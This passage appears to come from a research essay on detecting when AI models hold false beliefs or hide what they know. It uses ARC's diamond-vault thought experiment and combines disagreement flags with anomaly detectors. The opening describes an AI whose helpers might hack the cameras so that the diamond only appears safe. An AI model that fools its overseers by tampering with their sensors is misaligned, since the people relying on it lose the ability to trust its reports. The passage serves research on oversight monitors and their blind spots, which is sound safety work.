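An AI might delegate the job of protecting the diamond by hiring people or building another AI. The explanation of why the diamond appears safe would then include "the people it hired did what it asked", which could be true whether they protected the diamond or hacked the cameras. ARC largely accepts this point, but replies that an aligned AI may not know whether the systems it builds are aligned, and that ARC's own plan does not promise that all future AI systems will be. Disagreement flags do no better here, because no feature can track what the hired people did if the model doesn't know.

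MAD is no longer ARC's main focus. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, lists it as an optional part of the plan. According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help developers specify what they want in terms of causes, but he regards finding explanations at all as the main obstacle.

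### Using both signals

Developers could combine the two methods without waiting for a theory of explanation, by using disagreement flags alongside existing statistical detectors. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 questions are dangerous. Suppose a disagreement flag catches 90 of those, an anomaly detector catches 60, and each has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the two make mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

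| Rule | Dangerous questions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement flag only | 90 | 198 |
| Flag if either method does | 96 | 392 |
| Flag only if both do | 54 | 4 |

Flagging a question when either method flags it catches six additional dangerous questions but also raises 194 additional false alarms. That is a poor tradeoff if all errors are equally bad, but the candidates agreed on those six errors, so a disagreement flag would never have caught them. Requiring both methods to flag a question makes almost every flag correct but misses nearly half of the dangerous questions. This stricter rule could be a good way to decide which flags reviewers examine first.

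The combination of signals could also guide the response. If the candidates disagree and the mechanism is normal, a trustworthy label for the question would help most. If they agree and the mechanism is anomalous, consulting the same candidates again would help little, and operators should check the outcome directly, for instance by opening the vault. If the candidates disagree and the mechanism is anomalous, refusing seems sensible wherever that is safe.

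The two methods are probably less independent than assumed, because both read the same activations and miss the same false beliefs. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations mostly made the same distinctions, with correlations of up to 0.99. Detectors based on the effects of different parts of the network were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

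EleutherAI's original detector already partly combined the two methods. It fitted a probe at each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs. Such a detector can learn which disagreements are routine. If two layers usually differ on a certain kind of question, it need not flag the difference, and it could even flag sudden agreement. But EleutherAI's detector did considerably worse when the names varied, so learned patterns of disagreement may be as fragile as other statistical signs.

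Researchers could use the quirky models to test directly how much the two signals overlap. They could keep only the easy questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, and search for features that fit those labels. One feature might track the correct answer and another Bob's answer. They could then count how many of the model's wrong answers on the hard questions each method flagged, and how many only one method flagged.
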